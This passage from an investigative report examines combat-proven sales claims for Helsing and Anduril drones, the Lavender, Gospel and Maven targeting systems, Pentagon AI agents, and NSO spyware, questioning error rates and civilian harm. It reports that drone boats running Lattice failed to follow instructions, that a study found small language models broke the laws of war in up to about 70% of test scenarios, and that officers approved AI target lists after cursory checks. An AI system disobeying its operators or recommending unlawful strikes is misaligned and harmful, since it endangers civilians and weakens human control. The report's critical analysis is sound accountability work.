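Away from the front, the HX-2 has continued to do well. Litnarovych's *Ukraine-Proven Helsing HX-2 Drone Gets US Army Trial Run in Lithuania* relays a count of 15 hits and 2 near misses from the American exercise, where Helsing's hardware and software engineers were on site. A company representative called the drone "Ukraine-proven" four months after the company said the Ukrainian flights were too few to judge.

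In the autumn, the HX-2 spent three weeks at a European Defence Agency trial in Portugal. *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that Helsing claimed a "100% strike rate" there, including against moving targets and with satellite navigation fully jammed. This is a harder test than hitting a stationary truck in clear conditions. But the claim comes from the seller and doesn't include the number of shots. Jamming satellite navigation also differs from jamming the drone's video link, which was one of the reported problems in Ukraine.

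Both German drones then passed live-fire trials in the week of 9 November 2026. Höller reports in *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (2026) that the trials covered the final approach and the warhead, and that the procurement office did not disclose the number of shots or the success rates. The drones had not yet completed qualification, but the Bundeswehr expected its first deliveries by the end of the year. Denmark is also introducing the Virtus, and its reconnaissance regiment is the first Danish unit to finish training on it, according to hartpunkt's *Dänische Aufklärungstruppe führt Loitering-Munition-System Virtus ein* (2026).

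The most useful new evidence may already exist in Ukraine. An unnamed industry source told Rozouvan in October that Ukrainian forces had flown thousands of HX-2 missions since October 2025, and that demand was growing in areas where other drones could not get a Starlink satellite connection. The source referred to "our end-users", so this too sounds like a seller's account. The claim also implies a very steep increase, because Helsing had counted only a few dozen drones at the front in January. If the claim is true, there have now been enough flights to judge the drone. With the outcomes of 1,000 flights, failed launches included, Helsing or the Ukrainian army could state its hit rate to within about three percentage points. Helsing did not answer when DW asked for the current hit rate in April.

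## Anduril: battle-ready claims, test crashes and continued orders

Helsing's strike drone has at least some published results from the front, but the American company Anduril has promoted its drones on their service in Ukraine without publishing a hit rate for any of them. Palmer Luckey, who created the Oculus virtual reality headset, founded Anduril with several partners in 2017, and Brian Schimpf, an engineer, runs it. The company sent two kinds of drone to Ukraine. The Altius is a winged drone launched from a tube and, depending on the model, is used for surveillance or as a loitering munition. The Ghost is a reconnaissance drone that looks like a small helicopter.

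### What Anduril claimed

Anduril has described the Altius as battle-ready, according to Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*. Calibre Defence's *Altius-700M destroys an air defence system during tests* quotes a 6 March 2025 post in which Luckey wrote that Altius drones had "taken out hundreds of millions of dollars worth of Russian targets", some of them protected by electronic warfare. Militarnyi's *Anduril Founder* reports that he repeated the figure in July 2025 for Anduril's weapons in general.

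The value of destroyed targets can't be converted into a hit rate. Suppose an army uses 100 drones and 12 of them hit air defence vehicles worth $20 million each. The maker could truthfully claim $240 million in destroyed equipment, although the other 88 drones failed.

Claims of combat use have also carried over from one Altius model to another. C-UAS Hub's *Anduril reports successful test of Altius 700M loitering munition* cites "battlefield operations in Ukraine" as proof of the Altius family's performance, though the article is about a test of the 700M, which can carry up to 33 pounds (15 kilograms). The War Zone's *Our First Look At The ALTIUS-700M Loitering Munition Obliterating A Target* also covers the 700M and calls the Altius-600 "combat-proven in Ukraine." The 600's record would be useful evidence about the 700M only if the two share the parts that jamming affects, such as radios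 and navigation.

### What happened in Ukraine

Anduril sent about 40 Ghost drones to Ukraine early in the war. Reuters interviewed more than a dozen people, including former Anduril staff, military officials and people who worked with drones at the front. Four people said the drones struggled against Russian electronic warfare and frustrated Ukrainian soldiers. One source said the company had misunderstood how terrain and jammed satellite navigation could throw a flight off course. Anduril's spokesperson, Shannon Prior, replied that "everyone was having problems" with jamming. That is largely true, since many American drones failed in Ukraine.

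Anduril then redesigned the drone and delivered the new version, the Ghost X, to the front in December 2023. Janes described the Ghost X as designed to work where satellite navigation is unavailable. Anduril says it met new performance standards in Ukraine and in electronic warfare tests run by the US government. If so, battlefield testing worked much as it did for the V-BAT, although in the V-BAT's case a Ukrainian pilot publicly vouched for the jamming test. Reuters' *Drone crashes and severed fingers* has since reported accidents at the V-BAT's maker too.

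The Altius, of which Anduril sent about 100 to Ukraine in 2023, performed worse. According to a summary in Militarnyi's *SSU Abandons Altius Attack Drones after Failures at Front*, The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) reported that the drones lost communication and missed their targets, and that Ukraine's security service, the SSU, stopped using them in 2024. Luckey's "hundreds of millions" post came after that. Anduril says its engineers have worked beside Ukrainian units almost continuously, so the company probably knew that a major Ukrainian user had abandoned the drone.

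Other users may have had better results. Anduril maintains that Ukraine still uses the Altius, and Britain's Ministry of Defence told Reuters that the Ukrainian Navy was satisfied with a later delivery. The navy and the SSU could both be right, since they received different batches and possibly flew different missions. Ukraine's armed forces declined to comment, citing state secrecy laws, so outsiders have only the accounts of anonymous critics and of parties with a stake in the drone's success.

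Anduril has conceded part of the criticism. In a blog post quoted by Chomsky in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, the company wrote that the Altius and Ghost struggled early in the war, when jamming left many drones with hit rates of 10 to 15%. The figure appears to describe drones in general, and Chomsky doesn't say whether failed launches counted as attempts. Schimpf went further in an interview with Garfinkle (2026) in *Inside Anduril*, admitting that the Altius did not match Ukraine's needs because Anduril had designed it for launch from aircraft, while Ukraine needed a cheap drone that it could launch from land and produce in large numbers.

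### The crashes and their causes

In November 2025 a US military plane released an Altius drone over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The drone nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground. Soon afterwards a second Altius spiralled to earth in a separate test. Reuters found both crashes described in an Air Force test summary, and Air Force Special Operations Command confirmed that the demonstration had taken place.

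These crashes fit poorly with Schimpf's explanation. He said that the Altius was built for launch from aircraft, but at least the first drone failed in that role. Prior said that Anduril tests its systems "to the limit", but Reuters reported that the first test was meant to see whether the drone could fly and conduct surveillance. The test may still have been harder than it sounds if the aircraft or the drone's configuration was new.

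News coverage often treated these events as failures of autonomous weapons, but the known causes vary.

| Event | Reported cause | Kind of fault |
|---|---|---|
| Ghost in Ukraine, early in the war | Jammed satellite navigation, difficult terrain | Navigation design |
| Altius in Ukraine, up to 2024 | Lost communication under jamming | Radio link |
| Ghost X at a US Army exercise in Germany, January 2025 | Problem with a rotor | Probably mechanical |
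| Altius launch tube recoiling in a check before a demonstration | Software error | Launch software |
| Two Altius crashes at Eglin, November 2025 | None published | Unknown |

None of the five is a clear case of an AI system making a bad decision. The Altius's trouble in Ukraine might even reflect too little autonomy, since a drone that can guide itself to a target depends less on its radio link. OECD's *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat*, another computer-generated entry, describes the crashes as malfunctions of AI systems, although no cause has been published. A naval exercise in May 2025 provides a better example of an autonomy fault. According to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, more than a dozen drone boats running Lattice, Anduril's control software, stopped because they had not followed their instructions.

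Buyers need a different check for each fault. An inspector can find a misaligned wing on a single drone before it flies. A software error can be present in every drone that runs the same version, and weakness against jamming may not appear until a drone is jammed.

Mechanical faults can also endanger people. A video of the accident in Germany shows the Ghost spinning out of control and crashing near soldiers. Anduril said that it fixed the rotor problem and that soldiers then flew the drone successfully in the same exercise. An Army spokesman praised its performance in cold, in heat and at high altitude, but said units wanted better power management in extreme cold.

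### What each buyer could have known

Kadidal's *Taiwan acquires first batch of Altius-600M loitering munitions* reports that Taiwan asked the US government in 2024 for up to 291 Altius-600Ms. The order was worth an estimated $300 million, according to WIRED's *Anduril Wants to Own the Future of War Tech*. That is about $1 million per drone, although the price may include launchers and training. When the first batch arrived in August 2025, Taiwan's defence minister promised "immediate combat power".

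Taiwan could not have known about the Eglin crashes when it ordered the drones, but it could have asked about jamming in Ukraine, and had good reason to, since China would presumably jam its drones in a war. Public accounts don't show whether Taiwan asked, or whether the SSU had already abandoned the Altius when Taiwan ordered it. By November 2025 Taiwan's army had received 131 drones, and it declined to discuss their performance. A Taiwanese headline in the OECD entry, dated just after Reuters's story, reported that the purchase was continuing as normal. By March 2026 Anduril had delivered nearly all of the drones. Taiwan therefore kept to the order after it knew about the crashes, though cancelling a half-delivered order might have been costly.

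Britain announced its £30 million purchase on 6 March 2025, the same day as Luckey's post. According to Janes, the package contained both 600M and 700M models for use against Russian forces in the Black Sea. A British-led international fund paid for it. The SSU had stopped using the Altius the year before, but the press did not report this until November. Ukraine could have told Britain privately, and Britain may have judged that the drones would do better at sea. The ministry's published comments do not show whether either happened.

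The Pentagon announced another Altius purchase, worth up to $50 million, on the day of the Air Force demonstration. Officials must have prepared the purchase beforehand, so the crashes almost certainly played no part in the decision. But the United States had an obvious reason to find out about the drones' problems in Ukraine because, according to WIRED, it had paid for the first ones sent there. The contract covers "testing, training and supportability", which suggests that the Pentagon may have wanted some of these drones for finding faults rather than for combat. A purchase of this size would not normally need the independent operational test that US law requires for major programmes.

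In March 2026 the US Army expanded its deal with Anduril to as much as $20 billion over ten years. This is the only large contract for which the buyer certainly had access to the reports, because the crashes and the SSU's decision had by then been in the news for four months. However, the Army may spend less than the full amount, and Garfinkle does not link the deal to the Altius or the Ghost. The Army may have valued Lattice enough to overlook trouble with two drones.

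### The case for failing often

Responding to the reports for Anduril, Prior told Reuters that the documented failures were "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests. In the blog post, published after Reuters contacted the company, Anduril said "we do fail … a lot" and described thousands of tests a year by more than 200 engineers at six sites.

Both answers can be true only if the press found a small fraction of the failures. Two crashes in 300 comparable flights would be an excellent record, but Reuters could not determine how many Altius flights had failed. The company's thousands of tests do not provide that total either, because they cover many products. A buyer would need results for one model in one configuration, launched the way the buyer intends to use it.

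Prior also said that the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours. Like Elsight's flight hours, that figure leaves out failures. Anduril's evidence for the Ghost X is more detailed. One Army brigade flew it for over 200 hours in nearly 400 sorties and, Anduril says, performed "300 percent more effectively" against the opposing force than units without it. Chomsky's account does not explain how effectiveness was measured. Any decent reconnaissance drone might give a brigade a similar advantage, so the comparison is weak evidence that the Ghost X is more reliable than its competitors.

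Schimpf's other explanation was that established contractors were fighting back. "They're gonna fight dirty," he told Albergotti (2025) in *Anduril CEO*. Rivals may well have helped reporters, but their motives wouldn't change what the Air Force wrote in its test summary. Albergotti thought Anduril was "doing very well" if failed tests were the worst criticism of it. That would be reasonable if the failures had happened only in tests, but Ukrainian forces had depended on the Altius in a war.

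Failing often on a test range is sound engineering if engineers study each failure before the next test. Crashes over empty ground cost money but produce data, and a company that never has one may be testing too gently. The Ghost X suggests that Anduril can learn from failure. But a former worker told WIRED that, under pressure to keep testing the Altius, the team sometimes began one experiment before processing the data from the last. Engineers "can't even learn from the test", the worker said. WIRED also reported that wings sometimes came out of assembly misaligned, though the team inspected or tested every drone by hand. Anduril refused to answer WIRED's detailed questions, called some of the claims inaccurate or misleading, and objected to the reliance on former employees. Luckey later dismissed some of the investigation as "whining", according to The Next Web (2026).

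Even if Anduril learns from every crash, rapid development does not justify calling a drone battle-ready while that development is still under way. If engineers are still finding out whether a drone will fly after release, the company can reasonably call it promising, but a buyer who hears "battle-ready" will assume they already know it will. The claim would be defensible if Anduril named the version and the task it was ready for, and reported the number of failures. Anduril may give some buyers this information privately, but its public statements about the Altius before November 2025 were mostly about successes.

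The company's best argument is that waiting can also do harm. It cited the view that "an 85 percent solution" in soldiers' hands today is better than a perfect one that arrives too late. US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used almost the same words at an Anduril factory in early 2026. This is often right for a country under invasion. But the 85% is a figure of speech, and the only hit rates in Anduril's reply were 10 to 15%. A buyer who knows that most of the drones could miss may choose differently from one who expects most of the capability early.

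Schimpf says he asks customers whether they want a product as it is or would rather wait another year. "Almost always the answer is: 'I'll take what you got right now,'" he told Garfinkle. This is unusually direct evidence that buyers prefer to get products sooner, although it is a seller's account of their views. The bargain is fair if the customer knows what state the product is in.

### New launches and contracts in 2026

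Anduril has concentrated on launching the larger Altius-700 from helicopters. In March an Apache at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona fired one with a rocket booster, the first such launch, according to Defence Connect's *Anduril announces launch of Altius-700 loitering munition from Apache attack helicopter*. In August the company posted footage, reproduced in GeenStijl's *Anduril lanceert Altius-700 'loitering drone' met bereik van 460 kilometer* (2026), of a launch from a Black Hawk at another Army event. Anduril said that a team of Altius-700s had found a target autonomously, shared the data and struck. This is harder than flying and watching, and Army crews took part, but both accounts of success come from Anduril, and two launches are too few to establish a success rate.

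Garfinkle saw a less polished test at the company's range in Texas. The engineer in charge counted down to an Altius launch, but nothing happened. The drone took off on the second try.

Anduril is still expanding production. It plans to build the Altius at its new factory in Ohio as well as in Atlanta, according to its job advertisement *Deputy Head of Production*. The company expects total revenue of $4.3 billion in 2026, up from $2.2 billion in 2025, and Schimpf hopes to sell the Altius in volume to Taiwan and Ukraine. But when Garfinkle asked about Ukraine, Schimpf said that if the war began a year from now, he would send the Barracuda, a long-range missile, first.

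## Targeting software in Gaza and in the US military

Someone can usually see whether an Altius hit the vehicle it was launched at. Software that helps an army choose targets is harder to judge, because a bomb can hit the intended house even when that house should never have been a target.

Targeting software searches large amounts of drone video, satellite images, radar tracks, intercepted communications and other data for patterns linked to military targets. It then suggests targets, which may appear as a box around a truck on a screen or a list of names, and a person decides whether to attack. The Israeli military uses Lavender to suggest people and the Gospel to suggest buildings. The American data company Palantir built the US military's Maven Smart System, which also helps to pick the weapon. Palantir sells Maven to other governments too, so Maven's combat record can serve as a sales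 claim.

### Why "it worked" is hard to define

Targets per day and minutes saved are easy to count because the software can log them. It doesn't log which targets were wrongly chosen, so somebody has to find out who was in the building and why the army thought it was a military target. People who can reach the site usually can't see the army's intelligence, and the army may be unable to reach the site or unwilling to publish what it learns.

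Even a correct detection can lead to a wrongful death. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the casualty monitoring group Airwars, describes an attack during the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria. Computer vision from Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that led to the Maven Smart System, detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed. The ground commander called in the attack, which killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, a farm labourer named Barakat. Barakat said they had been driving home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

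The software correctly detected a vehicle. If Barakat's account is right, the mistake was to treat that vehicle as a threat, which a score for vehicle detection would not reflect. Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, so for seven years outsiders could not have counted the attack for or against the software.

### Lavender and the Gospel

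Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from an April 2024 article by Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine, which relied on anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. Nover, in *Israel's lethal AI*, cites the Guardian's report that the program had identified 37,000 potential targets, all suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The magazine had earlier reported on the Gospel, known in Hebrew as Habsora. According to The Conversation, the Gospel generates targets "almost automatically", and a former intelligence officer called it "a mass assassination factory". A third program, Where's Daddy?, alerts the military when people marked by Lavender return home, often to their families.

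Speed was an explicit aim. In a 2021 book, the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, argued for a machine that could produce thousands of potential targets during a war. He wrote of a "human bottleneck" both in finding targets and in approving them, in a passage that AllSides' *'Lavender'* (2024) reproduces. But the people who slow down approval might also notice mistakes.

+972 reported that early in the Gaza war, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence. An extract in Longreads (2024) quotes one source who spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure the target was male. The officers did this although they knew that the system made what they regarded as errors in about 10% of cases.

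The military disputed this account of human involvement, saying that the software's output is only advisory and that people still make the key decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). It did not deny that Lavender exists. Both accounts could be true in a narrow sense, because an officer who approves a name after 20 seconds has still made the decision. The more important disagreement is over how often officers looked further, and neither side has published records that would settle it.

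At a 10% error rate, about 100 of every 1,000 suggestions are wrong. How many of those errors are caught depends on the review. If a team has 50 hours a day for checking, it can spend 30 minutes on each of 100 suggestions, but only 3 minutes on each of 1,000. The table's figures for the share of errors caught are invented, but a shorter check will probably catch fewer.

| Invented setting | Wrong suggestions | Share caught in review | Wrong suggestions approved |
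|---|---|---|---|
| 100 suggestions, 30 minutes each | 10 | 80% | 2 |
| 1,000 suggestions, 30 minutes each, ten times the staff | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| 1,000 suggestions, 3 minutes each, same staff | 100 | 20% | 80 |

With the same staff, ten times as many suggestions lead to 40 times as many approved mistakes. Even if the army hires enough reviewers to keep the checks as careful as before, the number of mistakes still grows tenfold. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review all 1,000 suggestions in under six hours, but checking that the target is male can't catch a man the software has wrongly marked.

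The 10% figure comes from anonymous officers, not an independent test, and it depends on whom the army counts as a militant. It also doesn't account for harm to bystanders. If Lavender correctly marks a fighter and a bomb kills him along with his family, the software has made no error by this measure.

The figure also doesn't show that Lavender chose worse than people would have. If analysts working alone had been wrong 15% of the time, the software would have lowered the error rate. But 100 choices with a 15% error rate include 15 mistakes, and 1,000 choices with a 10% error rate include 100. An army can therefore make its targeting more accurate and still kill more people by mistake if it chooses more targets.

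Toh and Ayoub wrote in March 2026 that inaccurate AI-generated intelligence about militants' identities and locations had informed Israeli strikes that killed scores of civilians. They did not give an error rate for either system.

These accounts describe Lavender and the Gospel as software that the army uses itself, and none of them shows anyone offering either system for export. An offer to a friendly intelligence service could stay secret, and Israeli companies could sell products built on similar methods, but neither possibility is evidence of a sale.

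### Maven and the war with Iran

Maven is much better documented because Palantir and the Pentagon promote it. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, reports that the version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models look for possible targets in drone or satellite images and put a yellow box around each. The user selects one, compares nearby aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack and watches the result, all in the same program. Large language models let users question the data in plain English and ask for possible courses of action.

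The United States used Maven heavily in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, as putting the total at "13,000 targets in 38 days", or about 340 a day. Vision of Humanity reports that Central Command counted 1,000 on the first day.

In an interview covered by Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026), Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, predicted that people would remember the war as the first large combat operation that AI had made "substantially more productive". President Donald Trump wrote that the company "has proven to have great war-fighting capabilities", adding "Just ask our enemies", according to NDTV. But when Al-Monitor (2026) looked into how Maven had performed in the war, the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment.

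The figures that officials did release mostly measure how much Maven is used. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that classified use rose 89% from one month to the next, and that daily use peaked at about 20 billion tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes. By September, Maven had more than 100,000 users, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), up from a reported 20,000 in May 2025. Soldiers who use it this much presumably find it useful, but people can rely heavily on a tool that is sometimes wrong, especially if they rarely learn of its mistakes.

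In exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven could match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had relied on more than 2,000, according to an assessment quoted by CSIS. Most combat claims lack such a comparison with an earlier way of working. This one compares output and staff, though, and CSIS gives no error rate for either group.

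Comparisons of wartime speed are less consistent. CSIS describes the first day's 1,000 targets as ten times what was possible before Maven. *Poland Purchases Palantir's Maven Software* (Weeks, 2026), an article for the campaigning website Antiwar.com, quotes a passage that puts the pace at more than double that of the opening phase in Iraq in 2003. If "more than double" means roughly double, American forces were already hitting several hundred targets a day in 2003, without Maven. The tenfold figure might still hold for a staff of the same size, but CSIS doesn't explain the calculation.

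### What the saved time is for

CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". One good reason to think so is that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and only 3% analysing it, according to Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven. Software that gathers the data could leave them far more time for analysis.

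Whether software gives analysts more time to examine each target depends on how many targets their commanders ask for. Suppose a batch of targets takes 100 hours of work, 97 to gather information and 3 to analyze it, and software makes the gathering ten times faster. Gathering then takes 9.7 hours, so analysts could spend the other 90.3 hours examining the same batch, about 30 times as long as before. But if commanders want ten batches in the same 100 hours, gathering again takes 97 hours, and analysts have to divide the remaining 3 hours among ten batches, so each gets a tenth of the analysis time it used to get.

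The same software could therefore make targeting safer or more dangerous. The public figures for Iran show that the number of targets rose, but not how long anyone spent checking each one. Language models could increase the pressure to check targets quickly. An anonymous official told Manson that the models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

Fast targeting has military value and sometimes humanitarian value. A missile launcher may move or fire before a slow targeting cell finishes its work, and the missile could kill civilians. This argument for speed is strongest for targets that are about to move and much weaker for buildings, which will still be there after another hour of checking.

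### What is known about accuracy and civilian harm

The clearest case for more checking is the strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first day of the war. It killed more than 170 people, mostly students, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), which cites a New York Times report that an ongoing American investigation had found the United States responsible. Breaking Defense notes that the school adjoined a Revolutionary Guard base and that the strike reportedly resulted from outdated intelligence. In December, Weeks wrote that neither the Trump administration nor the Pentagon had formally admitted responsibility.

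Weeks counts the school among the targets that Central Command generated with Maven. The other accounts don't establish what the software contributed. It may have suggested the building, ranked it or only displayed an old entry from another database. Breaking Defense points out that people made similar mistakes long before AI. But combining 179 sources quickly doesn't update any of them, and a faster process leaves people less time to notice that one is out of date.

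One strike isn't enough to estimate an error rate, and the Pentagon has not published a rate for the other targets. If 1% of the 13,000 targets were wrongly chosen, that would be 130 mistakes. Stanley said his office was diligently testing its algorithms and that people and machines checking each other could "drastically reduce the errors". Such a reduction is plausible, but he gave no results.

Shabibi tried to measure the effect of an earlier version of Maven, whose algorithms arrived at an American base in Somalia in December 2017 after training on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. He found that civilian harm increased after the algorithms were introduced, and he found no evidence that they had reduced it. In the version The Intercept published, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) makes the same argument against advocates who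 say that AI makes targeting more accurate.

His finding is a reasonable answer to a claim of proven improvement, but it doesn't show that Maven caused the deaths, because more strikes or different rules for them could also have raised the toll. The number of strikes the algorithms assisted remains classified, so nobody outside the military can compare strikes with and without them.

The military could make that comparison itself, but may be losing the means to do so. Toh and Ayoub report that the Pentagon has sharply cut its work on assessing risks to civilians. They also question whether it can get enough data to monitor performance from companies that treat their systems as proprietary. In the commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, Hudson (2026) adds that no rule requires a pause or an independent audit after grave civilian harm.

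### The contracts that followed

Maven was growing before the war with Iran. In May 2024 Palantir won a five-year contract to extend it to thousands of users at five US military commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). A year later the ceiling on the company's Maven contract passed $1 billion.

On 9 March 2026, nine days into the war, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a "program of record", which gives it a lasting place in the Pentagon's budget. He justified the order in his memo by the need to keep a "decision advantage". Officials had presumably prepared the decision before the first strike, so the war can't have been their main evidence. The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 then included $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system for coordinating strikes.

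NATO also uses Maven. In November 2026, Poland, a NATO member, signed a five-year, $300 million contract for its own version, as Warsaw Business Journal's *Ministry of Defense happy with purchase of AI from Palantir* (2026) reports. The Polish defence ministry repeated the "combat proven" claim in its own words, calling Maven, in Weeks's translation, the "most mature and operationally proven solution" that met its army's requirements.

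The claim was probably not decisive. Talks with Palantir dated back to 2023, well before the war with Iran, according to *Poland strikes deal with US tech firm for military AI tool* (Jones, 2026). Rzeczpospolita's *Polskie wojsko kupuje amerykański system. MON zdecydował* (2026) reports that compatibility with NATO's systems was a key criterion. An army that expects to fight alongside US forces has good reason to use the same software, regardless of its error rate.

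Poland may also receive a different product from the one used in Iran. Maven's language features ran on Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic. After Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk, which requires military vendors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. Anthropic has challenged the designation in court. If Palantir supplies another model, the record in Iran will be weaker evidence of how those features would perform for Poland.

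The Polish ministry says its forces will control the data and Palantir will have no remote access. That protects military secrets, but it also means Poland will have to find many of the system's mistakes itself.

TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reports that Palantir has begun to emphasise civilian protection, and links this to the challenge the company faces in a divided Washington. If politicians and buyers start asking for civilian protection, Palantir would have a commercial reason to measure wrongly chosen targets as carefully as it measures speed.

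### Agent Network

The Pentagon's next step is software that looks for options without being prompted. On 25 June 2026 it launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf). The agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders targeting options "within seconds", according to Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026). MeriTalk lists "predictive targeting" among their uses.

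The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) announced the project in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, which presents it as a key element of a strategy to accelerate military AI. According to CDO Magazine, Stanley promised "speed and accountability", with human judgment "at the center of every targeting decision". The Pentagon also says the agents will not select or strike targets autonomously.

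The commander can choose only from the options that the AI agents put on the list. If the agents leave out a reason for doubt, or the option of waiting, a commander using the system to save a few seconds may not notice. The +972 reporting on Lavender suggests that a formal human decision can involve little scrutiny when suggestions arrive faster than people can examine them.

In the announcement, the Pentagon promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" during development and after fielding. Richard and colleagues quote this promise but doubt that established test methods can support broad claims about such agents. The underlying technology also gives some reason for concern. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models on 136 scenarios based on past wars. Small models designed for field hardware broke the laws of war in up to about 70% of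 cases, while the leading commercial models did much better. The study did not test Maven or Agent Network, so their error rates will have to come from the Pentagon's promised trials.

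## Commercial spyware: secret use as a sales credential

This report covers commercial spyware alongside drones and targeting software, though spyware is mostly not AI, because companies sell it to many of the same agencies on the same kind of claim, that it has worked against real targets. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), for example, has bought from the Israeli spyware company Paragon as well as from Palantir and Clearview AI, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE to gain access to sophisticated foreign made spyware*.

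Once spyware is on a phone, its operator can read messages, copy photos and switch on the microphone. The best-known spyware is Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group. Its customers are governments, which keep their operations secret, so most public evidence about Pegasus comes from NSO or from people who found it on the phone of someone they thought no government should be spying on.

### How NSO sold Pegasus

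NSO presents Pegasus as a tool against terrorists and serious criminals. In a letter reproduced in OCCRP's *NSO Group Responds*, its lawyers told journalists that its technologies had helped prevent terror attacks. Some of these claims are probably true, since police do solve crimes by reading suspects' messages. But NSO says its customers' security needs prevent it from giving details. A buyer hears about the successes but doesn't learn how many investigations Pegasus didn't help, or how many people customers spied on without good reason.

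Companies sell much of their spyware in private. A Mother Jones article carried by Magzter describes a trade fair, closed to journalists, where intelligence officials met surveillance companies under digital displays with slogans such as "saving lives". The largest and busiest booths offered access to people's phones.

Serious customers could also get a demonstration. The New York Times reported in 2022 that FBI employees bought new phones in shops, set them up with dummy accounts and watched NSO's engineers break into them. The FBI confirmed buying a limited licence to test Pegasus and said it had never used the software in an investigation. The FBI's test is the closest thing in Pegasus's history to an independent trial by a buyer, but the agency did not publish a measure of how well the software performed.

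The war that began on 7 October 2023 gave NSO another example to cite in its favour. Israeli security services reportedly enlisted the company to help trace people whom Hamas had abducted. In November, NSO's lawyers at Paul Hastings cited the attack when they asked the US State Department for an urgent meeting. NSO had by then been on a US blacklist for two years. In January 2024 the law firm filed NSO Group's *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2023* (2023) with the US Justice Department as material it was distributing for a foreign client. Helping to find hostages would be a good use of spyware, but it is little evidence of how a different government would use the technology.

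### What a buyer can check

A demonstration shows whether the software can get into a particular model of phone on a particular day. Phone makers and app companies keep fixing the weaknesses that spyware depends on, so the result may not hold after the next update. *About Paragon spyware, Oxygen Forensics, and speaking in London* (Sandvik, 2026), citing a Wired investigation, reports that Paragon says its system becomes ineffective in about 12 hours without essential updates. Even a drone that changes 20 times a month has a record that stays relevant for longer. Past successes are still some evidence that the seller's engineers will keep finding ways in, which is largely what the customer is paying for.

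After the purchase, an agency can count how many phones it tried to enter and how many it succeeded in entering. It can't see what the seller's other customers do with the product, and it may not even know who they are. Yet their conduct may determine whether the seller is taken to court or blacklisted. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* (2026) describes how brokers and resellers make the market even less transparent.

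Checking the software itself is also difficult for an ordinary customer, who has much less power than a court to demand the source code. During a lawsuit by WhatsApp, an American federal court ordered NSO to produce Pegasus's source code. NSO failed to do so, and the judge sanctioned it for this and other failures, according to *Landmark summary judgment decision for Meta and WhatsApp* by Davis Polk, WhatsApp's lawyers.

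### Who the targets were

Independent evidence of spyware use comes mainly from Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, and Amnesty International's Security Lab. Both examine phones for traces of known spyware products. They can show that someone used Pegasus on a phone, but often can't identify which government did it.

In 2021 more than 80 journalists published the Pegasus Project, based on a leak of over 50,000 phone numbers. Forbidden Stories' *The Rise and Fall of NSO Group* describes these as numbers that NSO's clients in at least ten countries had selected for surveillance. ITPro's *Pegasus* reports that more than 15,000 were linked to Mexico. A number's presence on the list does not prove that the phone was infected, and NSO denied the allegations. Forensic tests are stronger evidence, and Amnesty's showed that someone hacked the phone of Hatice Cengiz, the fiancée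 of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi, a few days after he was murdered.

NSO replied that nobody had used its technology to monitor Khashoggi or the relatives the journalists had asked about. The Wire pointed out that this is in tension with another of NSO's defences, that it "has no visibility" into how customers use Pegasus. Both statements could be true if NSO inspects a customer's records after a complaint, but it would then be relying on records kept by the party under suspicion.

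Government officials and politicians have been targets too. Schneier's *NSO Group’s Pegasus Spyware Used Against US State Department Officials* discusses the hacking of nine American diplomatic staff. Φραντζής's *Σκάνδαλο Pegasus* reports that in July 2026 an investigation by 14 news organisations described Moroccan spying on journalists and on Spain's government.

Poland's anti-corruption bureau had Krzysztof Brejza's phone infected with Pegasus while he was running the opposition's election campaign. He told Rijtano (2026), in *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware*, that the operators took 85,000 messages covering ten years. He said they found nothing against him, so they altered conversations, and national television broadcast the altered versions.

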